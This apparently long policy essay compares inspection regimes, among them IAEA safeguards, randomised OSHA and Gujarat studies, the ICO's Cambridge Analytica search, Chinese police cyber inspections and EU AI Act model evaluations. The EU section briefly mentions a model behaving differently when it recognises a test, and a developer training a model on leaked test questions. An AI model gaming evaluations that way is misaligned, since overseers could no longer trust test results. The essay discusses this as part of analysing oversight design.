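The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, also sends inspectors into nuclear plants, but mainly to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Under the standard agreement from the early 1970s, a country without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material and where it is. Inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh and measure, and install seals and cameras. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", about enough for one bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They normally give a day to a week's notice and may visit only agreed points within declared sites.

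Iraq accepted these inspections while secretly trying to build a bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered an extensive weapons programme that annual visits to declared sites had almost completely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Some of the secret work took place at the Tuwaitha research centre, in buildings near those the IAEA inspected. Its inspectors could look further in 1991 only because Iraq had lost the war and the UN Security Council had forced it to admit them.

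In 1997 the IAEA's members approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. A country that adopts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can go to any building on a nuclear site and take environmental samples elsewhere to look for traces of secret work. They must usually give at least 24 hours' notice. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that two hours is enough if they are already inspecting a site and want to see another building there, or less in exceptional circumstances. Staff could hide documents in two hours, but samples could still reveal secret work because there wouldn't be time to remove all the radioactive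 dust from a workshop.

The protocol limits this access in two ways. Inspectors may not check everything "mechanistically or systematically", according to the text quoted in *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training course from PNNL, an American national laboratory. A government can also ask for "managed access", which lets it protect confidential information, for example by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. In the United States, a law reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the government to give the site's owner written notice first. If the owner refuses entry, officials can ask a judge for an administrative warrant.

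### When a state refuses

Countries choose whether to adopt the protocol, but it binds them once it is in force. By March 2023 it was in force in 141 states, according to the IAEA. If a government then shuts inspectors out, the IAEA cannot force its way in or impose a fine. Its board, which has representatives from 35 governments, can declare that the country has broken its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

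In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA see two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, which the agency had asked to visit after finding discrepancies in the country's plutonium records. North Korea then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for several years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002. In 2006 it tested a bomb, which other governments had failed to prevent despite the inspectors' warning 13 years earlier.

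In Iran, inspectors had the wider access only while the government allowed it. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. In 2005 the IAEA said even the protocol was not enough to clear up Iran's past concealment, and asked to interview individuals and see purchasing records. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2006, resumed in 2016 under a deal that lifted sanctions, and stopped again in 2021. Iran passed a law suspending all cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

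### An international inspectorate for AI

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and others called for an "IAEA for AI". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such an agency might develop. Government institutes would first test frontier models, share the results and agree on common standards. The agency would then check whether companies followed them, starting with published documents and remote monitoring. It would inspect data centres last, and only the largest ones, where inspectors might examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering.

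Belfield warns that inspections are "clearly a long-term goal". The IAEA took about 13 years from its founding to agree on a model for inspections and 40 years to reach the Additional Protocol, which governments acted on only after the discovery in Iraq. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. If an AI agency took even 13 years to agree on inspections, they would come many generations of models too late.

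The proposal includes a stronger response to refusal than the IAEA has. Countries that make advanced AI chips would stop large exports of them to any state that did not comply. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost its supply would soon fall behind. But this would work only against importers and would be hard to use against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and train many of the leading models. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, and that would leave China, another leading developer, outside the agency.

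The comparison with nuclear technology works best for the physical side of AI. Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of electricity, and the chips are difficult to make and hard to hide in large numbers. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas sensitive nuclear goods have between six and 59 manufacturers each. An agency that visited only declared data centres would miss an undeclared one, just as inspectors who visited only declared nuclear sites missed Iraq's secret programme.

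The comparison between nuclear material and AI models fails after training. Inspectors can measure the loss when someone removes plutonium from a store, but someone who steals model weights copies them and leaves the original untouched. Instruments can also measure how highly a country has enriched its uranium, but no instrument can measure how dangerous a model is, and the same chips can train a harmless or harmful model. Belfield replies that inspectors can monitor the training run, but accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computing power or across many small sites.

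The IAEA is also a poor model for preventing accidents. Its safeguards inspectors look for missing or secret material and would have had no reason to examine the lid at Davis-Besse, although Belfield writes that the agency monitors the safety of nuclear power plants. Separate IAEA teams do review reactor safety, but they come at a government's invitation and can only make recommendations. An AI agency with safeguards powers alone could confirm that a country had trained only the models it declared, without finding out whether any of them was safe.

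## Field experiments and a lapsed law: whether inspection prevents harm

Accident records are a poor guide to whether inspectors prevent accidents, because inspectors tend to go where accidents have already happened. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency whose inspector Bill Barlow turned away, made about 36,000 inspections in 2015. More than half followed an accident, a complaint, a referral or some other prompt (Li and Singleton, 2017, *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*). A simple comparison would therefore show more injuries at inspected workplaces than at others, which could be misread as evidence that inspections cause injuries.

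Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit tends to make inspection look more effective than it is. A factory that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not anyone visits. Inspectors also often make firms keep fuller injury logs, so recorded injuries can rise while actual injuries fall.

Choosing inspection sites by lottery avoids bias in which workplaces receive a visit. OSHA and its state partners have good reason to use one, since they can visit fewer than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces they cover, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

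### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees. Each match came from the same industry and region, and where several firms fitted, the researchers chose the one closest in size. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which avoided the problem with employers' injury logs.

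Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the firms they were matched with, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of that was savings on compensation. The rest was an estimate of avoided indirect costs, such as lost production, based on a survey in which many executives put the indirect costs of an injury at two to five times the direct ones.

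The researchers found no sign that inspection hurt the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of their matches. The evidence that inspection did no harm is stronger for jobs than for sales, because the confidence intervals extend to a fall of only 0.5% in employment but 8.4% in sales.

Levine described the study as a randomised trial, but the Department of Labor disagreed in its review and rated the evidence "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names, so they built their own comparison group. Inspectors could also skip some of the workplaces on their list, and a few of those may have ended up in the comparison group. The reviewers were reassured by the similar injury trends in both groups before the inspections.

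The study also could not count injuries that firms prevented because they feared an inspection, even though none took place. It therefore measured the effect of one more inspection, and the effect of having an inspectorate at all may be larger.

### The federal lottery and better targeting

OSHA held a bigger lottery. It listed workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average and, for many of them, randomly chose which to inspect each year. Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied the draws from 2001 to 2010, which covered 13,251 workplaces. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, being selected cut the number of injuries that kept someone off work by 3% over that year and the next three. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it selected, so the effect of an actual inspection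 was about 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the published paper by Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), gives a larger estimate, that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9%. Part of the gap comes from the longer period, and another part probably comes from adjusting for OSHA's later inspections of 24% of the workplaces not selected in the draw. The 4% figure still deserves some weight, because the researchers had committed to that calculation in advance. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so even on the lower estimate the agency spent only about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, excluding employers' spending on compliance.

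A study can miss the effect of inspections completely if firms in the comparison group are inspected too. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research body, describes two randomised studies of targeted inspections, only one of which found a positive effect. In the other, firms outside the programme were much more likely to have had a recent inspection.

Estimates from other methods vary widely. Li and Singleton compared workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on OSHA's priority list with workplaces just below it, and estimated that an inspection cut injuries by about 20%. But when they used only data collected in 2007, the effect was small and statistically insignificant, much like the result of the Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016). Most earlier research had found little or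 no effect. Together, the studies suggest that a typical inspection of a dangerous workplace prevents between a few per cent and a tenth of its injuries.

OSHA might prevent more injuries by choosing different workplaces to inspect. Johnson and his co-authors used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that targeting those workplaces could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual inspections did. Targeting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries could have done nearly as well. That is encouraging, because injuries are easier to predict than the effect of an inspection. These estimates are calculated from past data, though, and firms that learned how the formula worked might hide injuries to avoid inspection.

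### Extra visits to polluters in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of more frequent inspection in an experiment with 960 plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Working with the state's environmental regulator, they doubled the inspection rate for about half of the plants, chosen at random. The regulator also had to assign the extra visits at random, instead of sending inspectors where it thought they were needed. The plants that got extra inspections complied only slightly more often than the others.

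The regulator was already targeting its ordinary visits fairly well. It inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. It also reserved its costly penalties mostly for extreme polluters. A random visit was less likely than an ordinary one to reach such a plant, so it usually gave the owner little to worry about. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections at the plants with extra visits cost the owner, on average, about half as much as inspections elsewhere.

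The researchers then built a model of how the regulator and the plants behaved and fitted it to the experiment. In the model, inspections the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The experiment did not measure that ratio directly, so the estimate depends on the model being roughly right.

This result is in tension with the American warrant cases. In *Barlow's* the Supreme Court objected to inspectors' discretion because an official might use it to single someone out, but in Gujarat discretion made inspection work. A neutral plan can keep much of the benefit if it ranks sites by measured risk, as OSHA's list did, but it will lose what experienced inspectors know but cannot write down.

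Discretion also depends on good information. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The NRC made a similar mistake when it trusted the owner of Davis-Besse. A regulator can check its impressions of sites by inspecting a few chosen at random.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

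Many Gujarat plants also had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the readings to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the same four economists, reported a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

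Under the old system, the auditors' reports were very unreliable. Many readings fell just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit.

The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. This modest reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because of how the regulator used its penalties.

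The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements, and copying only one of them would be risky. Repeat measurements also require something a second person can measure. An engineer with the right instrument can show that an auditor misreported the dust from a chimney, but it is harder to prove that an auditor was wrong to call a safety plan adequate. That matters for AI laws that rely on auditors hired by the developer. Even so, auditors would lose their main reason to be lenient if the company neither chose nor paid them.

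### The chemical security law that lapsed

Researchers can also study what happens when a government gives up a power. In 2006 Congress, worried that terrorists might attack a chemical plant or steal from one, told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate security at the riskiest sites. The department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) the next year, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran the programme.

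A site that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to tell the government. By 2023 CISA had classified about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security*. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to come every two years to check that the site was following its plan. They didn't need to suspect wrongdoing, and normally gave 24 hours' notice. CISA could fine a site, order it to fix a fault or make it stop operating.

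The programme started badly. In 2014 Republican staff on a Senate committee found that the department had so far inspected almost none of the higher-risk sites, despite a budget of $595 million (Insurance Journal, 2014). The programme also relied on companies to declare themselves. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. Its owner had never told the department about the ammonium nitrate stored there, so the depot was not in the programme.

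By 2023 CISA was making about 160 inspections a month, enough to reach every high-risk site about once every 20 months. More than a third of the visits turned up a security gap, according to HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*. CISA officials told GAO that inspectors had found unmonitored intruder alarms, badly labelled hazardous chemicals and missing background checks on staff.

In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew the law for two years. Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported, and the law expired on July 28. Chemical companies worried about the risk to their plants. Paul said in a speech that companies had insured expensive plants before the government got involved, according to ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024). Insurance gives an owner a reason to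 protect the plant, but it does much less for people several miles away if the harm to them would exceed both the policy and the company's assets, or if a thief uses the chemicals somewhere else.

The lapse's effect on security is unknown. In its early warnings, CISA counted missed checks. About three months after the law expired, CISA's *Can we Afford the Risk?* (2023) said that more than 25,000 people with access to dangerous chemicals had gone unvetted, which is roughly the usual 300 new names a day multiplied by the number of days elapsed. It also said that the programme had improved security at high-risk sites by nearly 60%, but that figure appears to reflect new cameras, fences and training, and does not directly measure attacks prevented.

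In June 2026 CISA told GAO that it had still not assessed the effects of the lapse. GAO tried to analyse the old inspection records, but CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form. Congress had also ended the programme at every site on the same day, which left no inspected group for comparison. CISA had learned about security gaps mainly by inspecting, so losing that power also removed its best way to measure the damage.

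CISA vetted about 500,000 staff against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 who were on it. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. Whether this was good value depends on what the 13 would have done, and being on a watchlist does not mean that someone is planning an attack.

The law was still lapsed in late 2026. The roughly 100 inspectors at first moved to a voluntary programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, but job cuts then severely weakened that too. The number of CISA staff actively working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and the agency stopped most of its site assessments. Company representatives told GAO that they missed being able to discuss weaknesses frankly with inspectors who knew their plants. GAO recommended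 that CISA at least offer voluntary vetting against the watchlist, which companies cannot see. The department refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. If Congress revived the law, CISA would have to rebuild its staff and its list of high-risk sites.

### Common injuries and rare disasters

GAO's report describes no terrorist attack on a chemical site since the law expired in 2023, but that is very weak evidence that the inspections were unnecessary. If attacks happen at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is *e*<sup>−λt</sup>. At one attack a year, the chance of three years without an attack is still about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard the record since 2023 rules out only a rate higher than that. If the inspections had halved the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 1%, three years without an attack would be almost as likely without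 them (94%) as with them (97%).

An experiment would face the same difficulty. Suppose that a safety measure halves a 1% yearly risk of disaster, as in the earlier example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need about 4,700 firm-years of data with the measure and another 4,700 without it. That is feasible for restaurants, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and with five in each group the trial would take more than 900 years.

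Levine and Duflo could each measure effects because workplace injuries and industrial pollution are frequent. Their results show that inspectors can change how firms behave, and that who gets inspected and who pays the auditor both matter. But inspections that cut injuries by 9% may not cut the risk of a catastrophe by the same amount. The effect could be larger, if one visit catches the fault that would have destroyed the plant, or zero, if nobody knows what that fault looks like.

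A falling rate of common accidents can even mislead people about the risk of rare ones. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people after a tower was overfilled with petrol. A panel led by James Baker, a former Secretary of State, found that BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Measures that prevent many injuries, such as handrails and hard hats, don't stop a tower from being overfilled.

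Regulators can instead count near misses, as the NRC does with events that could have led to a serious reactor accident. Near misses are more common than disasters and more closely related to them than minor injuries are, but counting them helps only with dangers someone has already thought of. A regulator can also test its own inspectors by planting known faults and counting how many they find, or by sending a second team to repeat their work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

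## Data companies: the Cambridge Analytica warrant and China's police inspections

In March 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, took 16 days to get into the London offices of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Parliament strengthened the ICO's powers within two months. Chinese police can inspect a company's network routinely, without suspecting wrongdoing, and can carry out part of the inspection over the internet.

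### Sixteen days in March 2018

In 2014 one of Cambridge Analytica's companies hired Aleksandr Kogan, an academic whose Facebook quiz collected data on the people who took it and on their friends. He supplied personality profiles of about 26 million users. Facebook later asked the company to delete the data, and the company said it had.

The ICO opened a formal investigation into political uses of data in May 2017 and at first relied on letters. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, it could enter a private company's premises without consent only if it suspected a breach and obtained a warrant. A judge normally had to be satisfied that the ICO had given seven days' notice and that the occupier had unreasonably refused entry and had been able to oppose the warrant in court. The judge could waive these conditions if the case was urgent or if a warning would defeat the purpose of the visit.

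On 7 March 2018 the ICO wrote that it suspected an offence and would arrive at noon on 15 March. It wanted all the company's correspondence with Kogan's firm and any data that came from him. In *Dynamo Recoveries Limited v Alexander Nix*, High Court judge Moulder (2024) later reconstructed what happened next from letters and emails. On 14 March the company replied that it held none of Kogan's data, and offered to describe its dealings with him within a few days. The ICO called off the visit. The next day the company said the documents would take two weeks. On 16 March the ICO renewed its demand, this time for noon on 21 March.

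On Saturday 17 March, newspapers and Channel 4 reported a whistleblower's claim that Cambridge Analytica had harvested 50 million Facebook profiles. Facebook sent in its own auditors, but on Monday the ICO persuaded it to withdraw them because their search might compromise the investigation, according to Legal IT Insider's *ICO seeks warrant to access Cambridge Analytica systems as Stroz Friedberg* (2018). Cambridge Analytica missed a 6pm deadline for saying whether it would allow the ICO's visit, and that evening the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, announced on television that she would apply for a warrant.

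On Tuesday the company offered to commission an audit, or to let the ICO in if the two sides first agreed on the scope of the search. The ICO refused both offers. The company then promised not to delete anything while talks continued.

Finding a judge took time, and he adjourned the application for 24 hours, according to the German broadcaster DW. On Friday 23 March the hearing had to move to another courtroom because the recording equipment had failed, according to ICLR's *Weekly Notes* (2018). The judge issued the warrant at about 7pm. Officers went in at 8pm and searched for seven hours, according to the BBC's *Cambridge Analytica offices searched over data storage*.

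The MP Liam Byrne told the Commons that the company might well have used the wait for a warrant to destroy evidence (Parallel Parliament's *3rd reading* (2018)). Nobody has shown that it did. The court caused only part of the delay, because the ICO had warned the company 12 days before Denham went on television. The ICO could have asked a judge on 7 March to let it in without warning, though the judge might have refused.

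Moulder was more sympathetic to the company. She found that it had good reason to resist a search with no clear limits, and that the ICO seemed to be responding more to press coverage than to any lack of cooperation. But she was deciding whether the former chief executive, Alexander Nix, had failed in his duties as a director, not whether the ICO should have had its warrant.

### Preserving digital evidence

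A data company can delete almost any evidence, even through an employee in another country. A Victorian mill owner could send underage children out of the back door, but he could not hide the spinning machines. If a data company has encrypted its files, deleting a single key can make them all unreadable. Many systems also overwrite their logs after a few weeks, so a slow inquiry can lose evidence even at an honest company.

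However, deletion is often incomplete. Copies survive in backups, on laptops and with other companies, and specialists can sometimes recover deleted files. Wiping a disk the day after a regulator's letter arrives is also suspicious.

Investigators who get inside usually disconnect a computer from the network first, so that nobody can erase it remotely. They copy the disk through a device that prevents any change to the original. Then they calculate a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the data. If the original and the copy have the same hash, a court can trust the copy. One reason to keep other searchers out is that opening a file can change the dates recorded on it. Another reason, in the case of Facebook's auditors, was that they worked for a company the ICO was investigating.

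Before an inspection, a regulator can order a company to preserve material. This places little burden on the company and reveals none of its secrets, but it warns a dishonest company that inspectors are coming. Such orders are safer when they go to someone with no reason to delete the material, such as the firm that stores the company's backups.

### The Data Protection Act 2018

A new data protection bill was already before Parliament when the scandal broke. Its main inspection power was the assessment notice, which requires an organisation to let the ICO check whether it is following data protection law. Officials can enter the premises, examine documents and equipment, watch the organisation process data and interview its staff. They do not need to suspect a breach, so they can inspect before an incident occurs. Under the 1998 Act, the ICO could impose such audits only on public bodies.

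An organisation normally does not have to comply until its time to appeal has run out. If the ICO explains why the matter is urgent, it can shorten this period to seven days. It can demand immediate access only if it also suspects a breach or an offence, and never to a home. Without such suspicion, the ICO can still inspect, but it must give at least seven days' notice.

Ministers added the power to demand immediate access because of Cambridge Analytica. In the debate of 9 May 2018, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [Lords]* (2018), the minister Margot James said the government had reviewed the bill in the light of the Commissioner's experience. Its amendments also:

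- made it a crime to destroy, falsify, block or conceal evidence to frustrate a notice
- let the ICO demand information within 24 hours in very urgent cases, instead of seven days
- let it question anyone who might know about a breach, such as a former employee
- let it ask a court to order someone to hand over information, so that anyone who still refused would be in contempt
- extended warrants to files stored in the cloud that officers can view from a computer on the premises

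In return, a company can ask a court to remove the urgent deadline. The case was only part of the reason for these changes. The ICO had already used its *DP Bill House of Commons second reading briefing*, written for a debate two days before its letter to Cambridge Analytica, to ask for a way to enforce its demands for information.

A company that refuses an assessment notice risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That would deter most companies, unlike the £1,500 fine in Kilmarnock. Destroying evidence is punishable only by a fine. It is an offence only after the ICO has served a notice, so the law does not cover an employee who deletes files on hearing a rumour of a visit.

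The ICO still needs a warrant under Schedule 15 of the Act to enter premises by force. The old conditions of notice, refusal and a hearing still apply, with the same exceptions for urgency and for cases where a warning would defeat the purpose. A judge can now also issue a warrant when a company has ignored an assessment notice.

The ICO does most of its audits by agreement, though in 2018 it used assessment notices to examine the three main credit reference agencies, which hold financial records on most British adults. Its best-known audits involving AI, of companies that sell recruitment software, were voluntary, but the companies had a reason to agree because the ICO could have served them with assessment notices. In 2024 it reported that some of the tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and it made almost 300 recommendations.

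A 2025 Act also lets the ICO require a company to commission an expert report. The company pays the expert, as plants in Gujarat paid their auditors, but the ICO must approve the choice of expert.

### China's police inspections

China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued rules on internet inspections in September 2018. From that November, local police could inspect internet service providers and any organisation that used networks in its operations, on site or remotely (Morgan Lewis, *China issues new rules strengthening local authorities power to enforce cybersecurity*, 2018). The police did not have to wait for an incident or get a judge's approval.

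On site, officers could enter offices and server rooms, question managers and copy relevant information. At least two officers had to attend, with identification and a written notice from the police. Before testing a system remotely for weaknesses, they had to announce the time and scope, and they could not disrupt its normal operation. They could use what they learned only to protect network security. A company that refused an inspection risked a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000.

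New rules replaced these on 1 October 2026. They also cover anyone who handles data or personal information, including individuals. According to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026), police can scan networks for known weaknesses as part of their ordinary online monitoring. Police at city level or above can also carry out penetration tests, in which they try to break into a system as a hacker would. They must give three days' notice and may not test critical infrastructure remotely.

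According to Hunton, routine on-site visits to the more important networks are capped at one a year. The draft, the Ministry of Public Security's *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）*, required police to make one such visit a year and allowed them to add special inspections whenever they thought it necessary. A cap on routine visits gives a company very little protection if police can classify further visits as special inspections.

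Police who find a fault can penalise the company or order it to fix the problem. They can also send a warning letter about a risk when the company has not broken the law, as Infobae's *El régimen chino amplía la supervisión policial del ciberespacio* (2026) reports. These letters are useful for new technology, where a dangerous practice may not yet be illegal.

The police check ordinary security measures, such as whether a company has fixed known weaknesses and can keep out malicious software. They also check whether it records who its users are, blocks banned content, controls its recommendation algorithms and helps the police with national security cases. One inspection could cover both whether a forum is protected from hackers and whether the police can identify anyone who posts on it.

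The ministry said the 2018 rules needed updating to reflect newer laws on data and personal information, according to Xinhua's *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026). The new rules encourage joint inspections with other agencies to reduce the burden on companies, and require officers to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

Critics see an expansion of surveillance. According to UDN's *大陸網路安全新規10月實施 個人信息處理者納入監管*, Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, warned that police could now inspect gig workers who handle personal information, or people accused of receiving banned material. A former Shanghai lawyer, speaking under a pseudonym to Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster set up by the US Congress, asked how police would decide what to copy from someone's personal phone.

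The rules took effect in October 2026, so it is too early to know how police will use them. But the main safeguards depend on police restraint, since the same force issues the notice, carries out the inspection and punishes the company. Inspecting without a warrant is not unusual, and British workplace inspectors do not need one either. But they learn almost nothing about an operator's politics from examining a machine, and they do not work for the force that investigates dissidents.

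### Copying, remote access and records held abroad

Inspectors can often copy data and leave the original in use, which matters because losing its computers can stop a company from operating. Nix argued in court that the search and the seizure of equipment had contributed to the collapse of Cambridge Analytica, which went into administration in May 2018.

However, copying everything can take too long. The ICO eventually examined about 700 terabytes in its investigation. At one gigabyte a second, copying it all would take eight days, and officers could copy only about 25 terabytes during a seven-hour search. They therefore have to either take the machines away or choose what to copy, which requires some knowledge of the company's systems.

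A copy also creates risks that a visit to a factory does not. It may contain the records of millions of customers and can remain on the regulator's computers for years. If officials copied the weights of an AI model, thieves would have a second place to steal them from. Testing the model on the company's own machines would usually be safer.

Remote inspection, which the European Union can also use on AI companies, is cheap and can cover far more companies than visits can. But it shows only what a computer on the network can reach, and a company with three days' notice can disconnect its weakest server until the test is over. Penetration tests also give officials a list of ways to break in, and an intelligence service might prefer to keep one open, while a safety regulator would want the company to close them all.

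Records held abroad are harder to reach. The 2018 amendment on cloud storage lets officers examine a file on a foreign server if a computer in the London office can display it. A company could prevent this by cutting off the office's access before the officers arrive. Denham reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had been planning to move its data abroad to avoid the ICO's scrutiny.

The ICO would then need help from a foreign government or from the company storing the data. Since 2022 an agreement between Britain and the United States has let British investigators get data directly from American technology companies, but only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. Offences under the Data Protection Act carry only fines, so the ICO cannot use the agreement to investigate them.

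## The European Union's powers over AI models and AI companies' premises

The European Union's inspection powers over AI companies cover far fewer firms than China's police inspections. One set of powers applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The other applies to AI systems, the finished products that people use. OpenAI's GPT models, for example, are general-purpose models, and ChatGPT, which runs on them, is a system. EU officials can demand access to a model, including its weights, but the rules on models don't let them enter a building. For some systems, they can enter offices, seal rooms and get help from the police.

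Both sets of powers belong to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The powers over models come from the AI Act of 2024, and the Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. The right to enter premises comes from Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this law, better known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, also introduced stronger enforcement tools when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

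### Asking for documents, then testing the model

The European Commission normally begins by asking for documents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand information from a model's provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) to assess whether the provider is following the Act. The Commission does not have to suspect a violation, but it must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline.

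If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows testing to investigate "systemic risk", which applies to models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model is presumed to carry this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The AI Office can evaluate such a model without asking for documents first. It can do so after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, or without one. It must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the Board's consent.

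Neither trigger requires an accident, so on paper the Commission can evaluate a model before an incident, and no judge has to approve the evaluation. The Commission cannot do this by surprise, because it has to request access and give its reasons and a deadline. Before it requests access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about the company's own tests and safeguards.

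### As much access as an employee

Article 92 names source code and APIs, the interfaces through which other software sends questions to a model, and otherwise refers only to "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, specifies that officials can ask for the model weights and for access to the computers that host the model. They can have every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation needs it. The company must also remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation, so it could not restrict evaluators to a few questions an hour.

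The public version of a model usually has filters that block dangerous requests. Through an ordinary API, an evaluator can learn how well the filters work, but not what the model could do if a thief copied the weights and ran them without filters. An evaluator with the weights can test that directly. The regulation also lets officials inspect and change the system's state during an interaction, which could help them find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

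The Commission can also require a company to switch off logs that would record officials' activity, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. If the logs revealed the test questions, the company could train its model to answer them well. But companies also rely on logs to detect theft. If a hacker took over an evaluator's account while the logs were off, the company might not notice the hacker copying the model's weights, and it would have no record showing who was at fault. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own log, but the regulation does not require it to.

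The regulation also covers information that companies share in real time. The Commission must define how this sharing works and how long it lasts, so a company would at least know when it was due to end.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, either through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. To judge whether experts are independent, it looks at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. A stricter rule might leave too few candidates, since many people who can test frontier models have worked for or with the companies that make them. Unlike the plants in Gujarat, the company does not choose who checks it, but it can object to an expert if it gives reasons.

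### Fines and orders

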